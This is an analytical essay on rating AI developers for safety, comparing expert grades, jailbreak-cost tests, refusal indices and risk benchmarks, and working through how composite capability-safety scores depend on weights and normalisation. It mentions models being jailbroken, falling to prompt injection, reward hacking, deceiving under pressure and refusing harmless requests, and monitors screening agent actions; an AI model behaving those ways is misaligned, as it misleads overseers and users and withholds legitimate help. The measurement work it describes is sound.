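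Developers can also copy one another's safeguards. FAR.AI, a Berkeley research nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, credits the strongest ones it found to more than a year of steady investment. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that the methods behind them are public and already in use, so other developers have a proven way to get the same protection. A company that starts late could therefore get similar results for less money, because it would not have to pay to discover what its rivals already knew. A ranking by spending would place it below those rivals despite the similar results.

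Spending is a much better guide to safety results for safeguards whose design is public than for unsolved problems, where a high budget is evidence of effort but not much evidence of progress. Changes in one company's spending are easier to interpret than differences between companies, as long as the company keeps defining safety spending the same way. A cut to a developer's safety budget just after a rival overtakes it is useful evidence of how the developer responds to pressure, even if nobody knows how much the spending improved safety.

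### Grading what companies do

A company can count some of its own safety practices. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and its monitors screened every action before an agent carried it out. The monitors made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Infobae adds that another monitor reviews records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand for further analysis.

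The screening shows that Anthropic has a monitoring practice in place. The low rate of blocking is harder to interpret, because agents may rarely misbehave or the monitors may miss much of their misbehavior. To find out which, testers could mix known bad actions with ordinary ones and count how many of the bad ones the monitors catch.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is much broader, but relies on judgement. The institute's staff choose the companies and indicators, then collect evidence from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. A panel of outside experts grades each company in six domains, and the published scores are averages of those grades. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators, 35 of them from the previous edition. The two new ones cover how companies respond to serious incidents and how they govern military use of their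 systems.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How a company identifies, analyses and treats risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for extreme risks, technical safety research |
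| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published specifications, incident reports, policy positions |

The index also contains a few test results, including four indicators based on safety benchmarks. The indicators for technical safety research and support for outside researchers come closest to measuring investment. The July grades were as follows.

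| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
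| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades, which are rounded down. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. By contrast, the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta was 0.69.

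### Objections to the grades

Nobody outside the panel can recalculate the scores, because each expert decides how much weight to give the evidence and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. An average of 2.0 could mean that all seven experts gave a C, or that some gave an A and others an F. Publishing the grades without names would show how much they disagreed, which would help readers decide whether Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud means anything. (It almost certainly does not.)

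The Institute warns that a company's stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for its actual safety practice, and the reviewers criticised several leading companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause. The index partly accounts for this by assessing conduct as well as policy. Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, for instance, but the Institute found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Outsiders can find such conflicts between policy and conduct only where a dispute has become public.

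Companies score better on some indicators if they agree with the Institute. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A developer could test its models thoroughly and still oppose the ban. The military indicator raises a similar problem, because people who agree about how to test a model may disagree about whether its developer should work with armed forces.

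Mistral's complaint that the framework does not suit open models has some merit. One of the index's criteria is whether companies publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its own chatbot, but these have little to do with the safety of a model that other people run. Another is how well companies stop users from training away a model's safeguards, which is far harder once anyone can download the model. But that difficulty makes open models riskier in this respect, so a safety index should take it into account.

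Releasing open models cannot explain all of Mistral's low score, because Z.ai and Alibaba also release them and both scored more than twice as high. Mistral could publish a full safety framework, as the Institute recommends, without changing how it releases its models.

The Institute says that several Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulations rather than leadership by the companies. A precaution required by law is just as useful for preventing harm as a voluntary one, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if the law changed.

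The scale also separates companies poorly where standards are highest. In existential safety, six of the nine companies received an F and none did better than a D+. Reviewers called even the constructive efforts there "entirely inadequate". They may be right, but the grades cannot show whether Meta is closer to an adequate plan than Mistral.

### What happens to companies that do not answer

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the Institute's survey and took the top five places. Their scores average 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four developers that did not answer.

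Answering the survey directly helps a company's score, because engagement with the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If all domains had equal weight, as did all indicators within each domain, this indicator would make up one-sixtieth of the total. Going from the lowest to the highest mark on it would add 4.3/60, or about 0.07 points. That would lift Alibaba Cloud above Z.ai and give xAI a D-, but it would close very little of the 1.25-point gap between the two groups. The actual effect depends on the weights the experts chose.

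Not answering the survey probably matters more because it leaves gaps in the evidence. Of the survey's 34 questions, 16 are about whistleblowing policies, which are often internal, and whistleblowing accounts for three of the four governance indicators. Three more questions are about how companies use models internally before release. Without answers, the experts have to rely on public documents, so a company with good but unpublished policies may get the same grade as one with none.

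Answering the survey does not guarantee a good grade. Z.ai answered and received an F for governance because the Institute found no clear governance structure or channel for whistleblowers. Companies with something good to report also have more reason to answer, so the gap between the groups partly reflects a real difference in practices. The Institute could show how much not answering affects a score by publishing a range for each company that didn't respond. The lower score would treat undisclosed policies as absent, and the higher one would leave those indicators out.

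### What it costs to defeat a model's safeguards

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched on July 29, 2026, ranks models by test results. It measures how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, among other dangers. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area of risk.

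FAR.AI built its attacks from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models, in five areas of risk. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the group's press release, gives these results:

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Cost of finding one |
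|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 63 | 385 | About $58 |

The cost rises as successful attacks become rarer. An attacker needs about 16 attempts on average to find a working attack if 63 in 1,000 random attacks succeed, and about 56 if only 18 in 1,000 do. The headline costs are for an attacker who makes little effort, and an expert would do much better. If each attack counts at most once, about 77 percent of the expert-guided attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6 percent of the random ones.

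For the two strongest models, FAR.AI could give only a minimum cost. Even if 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. FAR.AI also cannot tell from this test which of the two models is safer. It stresses that passing does not certify a model as secure, because the group tested a representative set of attacks and deliberately held some back. Its dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with its own tools, which is not necessarily what someone would pay for the attack on a market.

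This is still much better evidence about safeguards than a company's own account. FAR.AI notes that developers have usually compared a new model with their previous one, which shows whether the new one is better but not how it compares with competitors. Here, all four models faced the same attacks under the same conditions.

The cost of a jailbreak does not measure how much harm would follow, though. An attacker gains less from jailbreaking a model that knows little biology than from jailbreaking one with expert knowledge. A weaker model might reasonably need less protection, so the cost is most useful alongside tests of what the model could do without its safeguards.

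FAR.AI also argues that security depends heavily on the weakest model an attacker can reach, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. If so, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards protect the public less while Grok and Gemini are easy to defeat. The safeguards are still relevant to judging Anthropic and OpenAI, since neither company controls what its rivals release.

### Refusing the right requests

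A model could pass FAR.AI's test by refusing every request, which would make it safe but useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index, launched on December 1, that is meant to prevent this. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. Four of its five evaluations are public tests. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to test whether models still refuse harmful requests when users try common tricks.

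The ranking of models can depend on how the share of harmful requests refused is combined with the share of harmless requests answered. If the first share counts for two-thirds of a weighted average, a model that refuses every request, harmful or not, scores 67. A model that refuses 60 percent of harmful requests and answers 75 percent of harmless ones scores 65, although it is far more useful. A harmonic mean, which falls to zero if either share is zero, would rank the second model first.

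The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with chemical weapons. Artificial Analysis leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. This makes the scores easier to defend than the Institute's grades, but also much narrower. A model could score well and still deceive its users, and the index does not cover whether the company protects whistleblowers or has a plan for more powerful systems.

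Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services. It runs open models on its own machines without separate safety filters, because a determined attacker would leave those off. Mistral might object to this as well, but the method reflects how people could misuse each kind of model. A business that adds its own filters to an open model would get a safer system than the one tested.

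Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models, helped develop the list of risks that accompanies the index. This gives them some influence over what counts as a risk, but the list is narrow and covers widely condemned harms, so there is little opportunity for favouritism. They could gain more by shaping later versions, which Artificial Analysis plans to extend to less clear-cut harms.

### How the same companies compare

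FAR.AI's test ranks its four companies in the same order as the Institute's index, apart from the tie at the top. Anthropic and OpenAI come first, followed by Google and then xAI. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would agree this well one time in 12. This is mild evidence that better practices go with stronger safeguards, but four companies are too few to establish it, and the order might instead reflect how much each company has to spend.

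The two measures differ much more on the gaps between companies than on their order. Google DeepMind was only 0.27 points behind OpenAI in the Institute's index, but OpenAI's model cost at least 50 times as much to defeat. Google was 1.36 points ahead of xAI, but its model cost only about five times as much to defeat as xAI's. Google also received the same C+ for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI. That grade does not contradict the attack results, because assessing a risk well and guarding against it are different tasks. However, a reader who knew only the grades would have been badly wrong about how well the models resisted attack.

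Tests of other dangers produce different rankings. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker with 17 benchmarks that Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The table compares some of the tracker's results with the July rankings; a dash means iAfrica gives no figure.

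| Company | Institute's score, July | Cost of a jailbreak, July | Reward hacking, December | Successful prompt injection, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | More than $14,200 | 4.1% (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | Slightly worse than Google |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | More than $14,200 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | – |
| Google | 2.01 | About $278 | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
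| xAI | 0.65 | About $58 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | – |

Google has the best result in one column and the worst in another, but with different models, so a company's rank depends partly on which model represents it. A business that uses only Gemini 4 Argon has little reason to care how Gemini 3.8 Flash behaves, but someone judging Google as a developer should consider both, since Google released both.

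Small differences in these test scores may mean little. The reward hacking test has 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one of them and never in the others would score 4 percent. The gap between OpenAI's 0.8 percent and Anthropic's 4.1 percent could therefore come from a single scenario. A single scenario could not explain the gap between either of them and xAI's 50.9 percent.

The prompt injection results also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. At least one of 15 attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for the worst model, an open one from Nvidia. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.16 percent for Google's model and 17 percent for Nvidia's. At that rate, at least one of 100 attacks would succeed even against Google's model about 14 percent of the time. Persistence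 may help attackers more than this in practice, since Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

Test results also go out of date faster than grades for practices. By December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all had newer models than those FAR.AI tested in July, and a developer can repair a weak safeguard within weeks. A whistleblowing policy or an arrangement for outside testing usually stays in place for several models. Tests are therefore better evidence about the models people are using now, but practices are a better guide to next year's models, provided the company keeps to them.

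## Combining the components into one measure

A single figure for capability and safety requires a common scale, a weight for each component and a rule for combining them. Each of these choices can change which company comes first. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its examples are countries, but the arithmetic is the same for companies.

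### Two companies under different rules

Suppose company A has a capability of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.2, while company B has 0.55 and 0.5. Both scales run from 0 to 1. Write *C* for capability, *S* for safety and *w* for the weight on capability. The two most common rules are

arithmetic mean: *wC* + (1 − *w*)*S*

geometric mean: *C*^*w* × *S*^(1 − *w*)

With equal weights, these and some other rules give the following results:

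| Rule | A | B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.55 | 0.525 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.42 | 0.52 | B |
| Weaker of the two components | 0.2 | 0.5 | B |
| Capability minus safety | 0.7 | 0.05 | A |
| Arithmetic mean, with a minimum safety of 0.3 | Fails | 0.525 | B |

With an arithmetic mean, a company's lead in capability can fully make up for poor safety. A geometric mean allows less of this, because multiplying by a small number lowers the whole result. A company that scored zero on safety would score zero overall, however capable it was.

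The weights matter as much as the rule. A is ahead by 0.35 on capability and B is ahead by 0.3 on safety, so their arithmetic means are equal when

0.35*w* = 0.3(1 − *w*), which gives *w* = 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46

A comes first if capability has a higher weight than that. For the geometric mean, the same calculation uses logarithms:

*w* × ln(0.9/0.55) = (1 − *w*) × ln(0.5/0.2), which gives *w* of about 0.65

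If the weight on capability is between 0.46 and 0.65, the choice of mean alone decides the ranking.

The race score is capability minus safety. It puts A far ahead because safety lowers a company's score. This is suitable for forecasting who will win a race, but it would be absurd as a measure of responsibility.

With a minimum safety requirement, high capability cannot make up for safety below a set level. If the minimum is 0.3, A fails no matter how capable it is. The drawback is that a small difference in safety near the minimum can change the result, so a company at 0.29 fails and one at 0.31 passes. Companies that already pass also gain nothing in this test from becoming safer.

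The minimum could instead rise with capability. If a company needs a safety score of at least 0.6 times its capability score, A needs 0.54 and falls short by 0.34, while B needs 0.33 and exceeds it. A could close the gap by becoming safer or by holding back its most capable systems. This rule fits the judgement of responsibility better than either mean does, although somebody still has to choose the 0.6.

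The OECD also describes methods that allow no compensation. They compare companies in pairs and add up the weights of the components on which each company is ahead. With only two components, A ranks first if capability has more than half the weight, and B ranks first if it has less. These methods ignore the size of each lead, so they discard most of the information in the scores.

### Putting scores on a common scale

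The example assumed that both components already ran from 0 to 1. Real scores come in different units, and normalisation puts them on a common scale. The two usual formulas are

min-max: (score − lowest score)/(highest score − lowest score)

z-score: (score − average score)/standard deviation

Google DeepMind scored 2.01 in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety scores. Min-max scaling converts this to (2.01 − 0.33)/(2.66 − 0.33), or 0.72. Its z-score is 0.92, meaning it scored 0.92 standard deviations above the average company, where the standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. Dividing 2.01 by 4.3, the highest possible grade, gives only 0.47.

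A company's min-max scores depend on which other companies are in the group. If A and B are the only companies, A scores 1 on capability and 0 on safety, and B scores the reverse. With equal weights they tie, however large or small the real gaps between them are. Adding company D, which is the weakest on both components and so comes last, breaks the tie even though nothing about A or B has changed. If D has a capability of 0.1 and a safety score of 0.15, B beats A by 0.78 to 0.57. If D has 0.5 and 0 instead, A beats B by 0.70 to 0.56.

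The same thing can happen with real scores. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, runs a dashboard that tests leading models directly. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains, its Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The Future of Life Institute collected these scores for its own reviewers in May 2026:

| Company | Average | Attacks on AI agents | Hazardous virology questions | Overconfidence | Lying under pressure | Deception in text games | Harm in text games |
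|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.8 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 |
| OpenAI | 42.3 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 |
| xAI | 47.1 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 |
| Z.ai | 54.5 | 75.8 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 56.3 | – | 99.5 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 57.7 | 68.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 |
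| DeepSeek | 60.2 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral | 69.3 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 |

Without Mistral, DeepSeek would be the worst in the table, and Google would have a min-max safety score of 0.10 on a scale reversed so that higher is safer. Including Mistral raises Google's score to 0.34, although its model is no safer. Z-scores also shift when a company is added, because the average and the spread change.

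Fixed endpoints, such as 0 and 4.3 in the Institute's grades, avoid this problem and make scores comparable from year to year. They work less well for capability, because models keep passing whatever level seemed like a sensible maximum.

The scale also limits the choice of rule. A geometric mean requires a true zero, which the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't have. Suppose one company has an index score of 180 and a safety score of 0.4, and another has 150 and 0.5. Multiplying gives 72 and 75, which puts the second company ahead. The index would be equally valid with 100 subtracted from every score, but the products would then be 32 and 25, which puts the first company ahead. Z-scores can't be used in a geometric mean because about half of them are negative.

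### What a weight commits its author to

A weight sets how much of one component offsets a given amount of another. Suppose a composite gives equal weight to a capability index from 0 to 100 and a safety grade from 0 to 4.3. One grade point then counts as much as 100/4.3, or about 23, index points. If the author instead assumes that capability scores range only from 40 to 60, one grade point counts as much as 20/4.3, or fewer than 5, index points, which is a fifth as many as before even though the weights are still equal.

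In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) criticises composites that hide such exchange rates. He calls a composite a mashup index when theory gives so little guidance that its producer is free to choose almost everything about it. His best-known target is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. He calculates that the 2010 version valued an extra year of life at $0.50 in Zimbabwe and at almost $9,000 in the richest countries. This unintended gap arose because the formula multiplied the components together, so with Zimbabwe's very low income, any gain in life expectancy added little to its score.

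A geometric mean of capability and safety would do something similar to weak developers. A company with a capability of 0.1 and a safety score of 0.6 scores 0.24. Raising its safety to 0.7 would add only 0.02, while raising its capability to 0.2 would add 0.10. The index would in effect reward a careful small company for competing on capability. For company A, which is capable and unsafe, the same formula makes safety worth 4.5 times as much as capability, which is closer to what most users would want. An author should therefore work out the exchange rate for several kinds of company before publishing, not only the leaders.

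The OECD calls weights value judgements whatever method produces them. Authors often ask experts to divide 100 points among the components, or they use opinion polls. Equal weights are the most common choice, and they can conceal the absence of any argument for them. (Indices that rank states face the same problem.)

Some methods set the weights from the data, giving more weight to components that are correlated. Ravallion points out that this makes sense only if all the components are signs of the same underlying thing. Capability and safety are different things, and these methods would also favour the safety tests that correlate closely with capability, which are the least useful.

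Ravallion's more promising suggestion is to estimate weights from outcomes. The World Bank's index of business regulation exists because people expect heavy regulation to slow growth, so he asks why its weights were not based on evidence about growth. The weights in a composite meant to predict which companies will cut safety could likewise be estimated from what companies have done. The weights in a composite meant to measure responsibility cannot be estimated this way, because no later event shows what the right score was.

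### Why equal weights do not give equal influence

Even a well-chosen weight may not have the intended effect. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If scores for publications have a much larger variance than the others, publications have much more influence on the result. The dean can fix this by using z-scores, which give all three components the same variance. But if teaching and administration also have a correlation of 0.7, each has almost three times the influence of publications.

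In published rankings, a component's stated weight can also differ from its influence on the final scores. Paruolo and colleagues measure that influence by how much the variation in the scores would shrink, on average, if the component were held fixed. In the 2008 Times Higher Education university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20 percent but only about 9 percent of the total influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ran from 11 to 33 percent, yet all four components had about the same influence because they were so closely correlated.

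The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index gives each of its six tests a weight of about 17 percent. A simpler measure that Paruolo and colleagues discuss, the effective weight, is the share of the variation in the average score that comes from each test. For the seven companies with complete scores, the virology test accounts for about 30 percent of the variation, attacks on agents for 23 percent, overconfidence for 22 percent and lying for 19 percent. The two tests based on text games together account for less than 6 percent. One of them, the deception test, barely separates the companies, since six of the seven score between 52 and 57. Seven companies is a small sample, but behaviour in games affects this ranking far less than the two tests' combined weight of 33 percent suggests.

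A composite of capability and safety would face this problem whenever one component varied more than the other. The Institute's nine safety scores, divided by 4.3, have a standard deviation of 0.185. Suppose the same companies' capability scores, divided by 100, have a standard deviation of 0.04. With equal weights and no correlation, safety would have about 21 times as much influence as capability, so the composite would rank companies almost entirely by safety. Using z-scores removes the imbalance but makes every score depend on which companies are included.

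### When safety tests also measure capability

A composite counts capability twice if its safety tests partly measure capability. Suppose half of a company's safety score reflects its capability and half reflects genuine safety. With equal weights, the composite is

0.5 × capability + 0.5 × (0.5 × capability + 0.5 × genuine safety) = 0.75 × capability + 0.25 × genuine safety

The author has announced a weight of 50 percent for safety and delivered 25 percent.

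*Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether this happens. The researchers used common benchmarks to derive a single general capability score that explained about 70 percent of the differences in performance between models. They then calculated how strongly various safety benchmarks correlated with that score and with the computing power used in training. They regard highly correlated safety benchmarks as prone to "safetywashing", in which a developer presents ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

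The Institute gives this as a reason for using the Center for AI Safety's six tests, which it describes as having a low correlation with general capability. At least one of them could still be affected. The overconfidence test compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on very hard academic questions. Suppose a model always states 90 percent confidence. If it gets 10 percent of the questions right, its error is 80 points. If a later version states the same confidence but gets 50 percent right, the error falls to 40 points.

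*Safetywashing* also warns that a low correlation with capability does not make a safety test good. Random scores would have no correlation with capability, but they would not measure safety.

No one seems to have published a full repeat of the 2024 analysis on 2026 models, and the later evidence is indirect. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports tests from late 2025 by Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers for catastrophic risks. Models that reason step by step scored far higher on capability than others, but about the same on safety, so Concordia's safety score does not automatically rise with capability. By contrast, larger models misbehaved less in Anthropic's preliminary audit results.

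An author could correct for double counting by predicting each company's safety score from its capability score and using only the difference between the actual and predicted safety scores. This would remove credit that some companies deserve. A rich developer may have both the most capable models and the most thorough safety work, and the correction would treat part of that work as a by-product of capability. The OECD gives a similar warning about the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 but could still describe different things. A correlation between safety and capability scores is a reason to examine what a test requires a model to do, but it can't establish on its own whether the scores count the same thing twice.

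### Missing scores

Alibaba has no score for attacks on agents, so its average of 56.3 covers five tests instead of six. This raises its average relative to the others, because most companies did badly on the missing test. If every company is averaged over only the five tests they all took, Alibaba falls from fifth to seventh of the eight companies. xAI also overtakes OpenAI, because xAI did much worse than OpenAI on the excluded test.

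The OECD distinguishes data that are missing by chance from data that are missing because of what they would have shown. High earners, for instance, are less likely to report their incomes. Filling gaps with the average of the other companies would raise Alibaba's risk score to 58.9 and put it sixth. This is fairly harmless if the gaps are random, but if a company withholds results because they are bad, the average is too generous, and no statistical test can detect the withholding.

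A zero can also stand for a missing score. The Institute's reviewers received results from HELM Safety, a set of five tests run by Stanford University. Google's model has 0.00 on the test for social bias, but its average of 0.87, the same as xAI's, matches the mean of the other four tests. Counting the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and move Google from joint fourth to seventh of eight, a bigger shift than most changes of weight would cause. Leaving the zero out is probably right, because the bias test accepts only exact matches, and a model that answers in the wrong format could score nothing.

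When evidence is missing, a range of possible scores shows the uncertainty better than a single score that fills the gaps with one assumed value. In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani rates how far AI developers let affected people influence their systems. He calculates each score three times, treating missing evidence as zero, leaving it out, or treating it as full marks. In his pilot, with missing evidence left out, OpenAI scores 0.32 based on about 40 percent of the indicators, and Anthropic scores 0.20 based on about 28 percent. If the gaps are spread evenly, OpenAI's range is about 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's is about 0.06 to 0.78. These ranges overlap so much that they give little basis for ranking one developer above the other.

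The same method gives Alibaba a risk score between 46.9 and 63.6, so it could rank from third to seventh. If its missing score lies within the range of the other companies' scores, its risk score is between 53.9 and 62.1, and it ranks between fourth and seventh.

### Testing how much the ranking depends on the choices

A sensitivity analysis tests how the ranking changes when the author's choices change. The OECD suggests varying the indicators, the treatment of data errors and gaps, the normalisation, the weights and the rule for combining the indicators. The author should set a plausible range for each choice before running the analysis, because ranges picked afterwards can make any ranking look solid.

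*Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2018) starts from an agreed minimum and maximum weight for each component. If everyone accepts a capability weight between 40 and 60 percent, the order of A and B under the arithmetic mean still depends on the weight chosen, because the order changes at 46 percent. Under the geometric mean, B is ahead across the whole range, since A doesn't overtake it until 65 percent.

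An analyst can also vary several choices together. If the capability weight is equally likely to take any value from 30 to 70 percent, and a coin toss decides between the arithmetic and geometric mean, B comes first in 64 percent of cases. The weight alone accounts for about 49 percent of the variation in who wins, and the choice of mean alone for 24 percent. The remaining 27 percent comes from the interaction between the two, because the choice of mean changes the winner only when the weight is in the middle of its range. Settling the weight would therefore do more to resolve the disagreement than settling the choice of mean.

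Errors in the scores can also affect the ranking. If A's true safety score could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, the weight at which the arithmetic ranking changes ranges from 0.50 to 0.42. With equal weights, A could then be level with the other company or clearly ahead.

Authors often summarise a test of alternative weights with the correlation between the old and new rankings, which can be falsely reassuring. Ravallion describes such a test on the World Bank's business index, which ranked 183 countries. The results under the two sets of weights had a correlation of 0.98, but one country fell from about 50th to 80th. With nine companies, a report can easily print the highest and lowest rank that each one can reach.

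### Six real companies

The table shows capability on August 12, 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, alongside two measures of safety. The dates do not match exactly because both safety measures are based on older models than those leading in August.

| Company | Capability, August | Institute's safety score (higher is better) | Risk Index (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First | 2.66 | 34.8 |
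| OpenAI | Joint second | 2.28 | 42.3 |
| xAI | Joint second | 0.65 | 47.1 |
| Google DeepMind | Lower | 2.01 | 57.7 |
| Meta | Lower | 1.32 | – |
| Z.ai | Lower | 0.88 | 54.5 |

Some ranks do not depend on the exact capability scores. Anthropic is ahead of every other company on capability and on both safety measures, so it comes first with any positive weights, any normalisation that keeps the order, and either mean. OpenAI also comes second under all these choices because it is behind only Anthropic on safety and is level with xAI on capability.

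If the Institute's scores are used to measure safety, xAI can rank anywhere from third to sixth, depending on the weight given to capability. It has the worst safety score of the six developers, but in July its best model scored 54 on the Intelligence Index, while Google's scored at most 50. The table gives the capability weight above which xAI ranks ahead of Google, using fixed scales of 0 to 100 for capability and 0 to 4.3 for safety.

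| If Google's capability was | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89% | 94% |
| 40 | 69% | 79% |

Google stays ahead under any roughly equal weighting on these scales. To overtake it, xAI needs 89 percent of the weight to be on the component where xAI leads, but only a little more than 50 percent if min-max scores are calculated for the two companies alone. The difference comes entirely from normalisation.

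Changing the safety measure has an even larger effect. On the Risk Index, xAI is safer than Google as well as more capable, so it takes third place with any positive weights. Nearly nine-tenths of its advantage over Google comes from the virology test. Among the eight companies with both scores, the Institute's scores and the Risk Index agree on the order of 23 of the 28 pairs. All five disagreements involve Google or xAI. FAR.AI's attack results support the Institute's order for these two companies.

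Anthropic's first place also depends on the choice of safety measure. AIR-Bench, another Stanford test that the Institute gave its reviewers, measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies. OpenAI scored 0.93, Anthropic 0.86 and Z.ai 0.94. With AIR-Bench as the safety measure, a high enough weight on safety would put OpenAI or Z.ai ahead of Anthropic. The choice of safety measure matters most, and an author who varied only the weights would miss its effect.

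The other two rules from the example also change the result. Under capability minus safety, xAI ranks above OpenAI however much weight safety gets, because the two are equally capable and xAI has taken fewer precautions. A minimum safety grade of D- on the Institute's scale would remove only xAI, while a minimum of C- would leave only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Why published indices keep the two apart

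No index published by December 2026 seems to combine a company's capability and safety into one score. The Future of Life Institute uses capability to choose which companies to grade, but not to grade them. Mushkani leaves capability out because the best systems often perform similarly on everyday tasks, so differences in how developers run those systems are more useful for choosing between them.

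Concordia AI's Risk Index is the closest thing to a merged score, but it rates models rather than companies. Concordia publishes it for each model alongside separate scores for capability and safety. Over the year to late 2025, the highest Risk Index any model had reached rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks and by 50 percent for loss of control. Because the index measures danger, a model does not get a better result for being more capable, which makes the index more like the safety gap than a league table.

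The Center for AI Safety ranks models separately for text, vision and risk. It does not explain why in its launch announcement, but its first results show a benefit of doing so. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first in both capability rankings and ninth for risk, while Claude Opus 4.5 came second in both and was the safest model, with a risk score of 33.6. A merged ranking could have placed the two close together and hidden the fact that models with similar capabilities differed greatly in risk. Separate rankings also help to expose safetywashing, because a gain in capability cannot raise a developer's safety ranking unless the safety tests partly measure capability.

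Averaging safety scores can also hide a serious loss in one area behind gains in others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites recent studies in which training a model to improve on one aspect of responsible AI, such as privacy or fairness, consistently made others worse.

### One number or a two-axis chart

Supporters of composites argue that a single number attracts attention that a list of indicators does not. According to the OECD, composites are also easier for the public to interpret and help hold governments to account. The same would apply to AI companies, whose executives can ignore a table of indicators more easily than a last-place ranking. Opponents would compile a good set of indicators but not combine them, because they consider any weights arbitrary.

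Mazziotta (2024), in a talk on how official statisticians build such indices, gives a more practical reason for combining indicators: the human eye cannot see more than three dimensions. This is a strong argument for an index with 25 indicators but a weak one for merging capability with safety, because a two-dimensional chart can show both.

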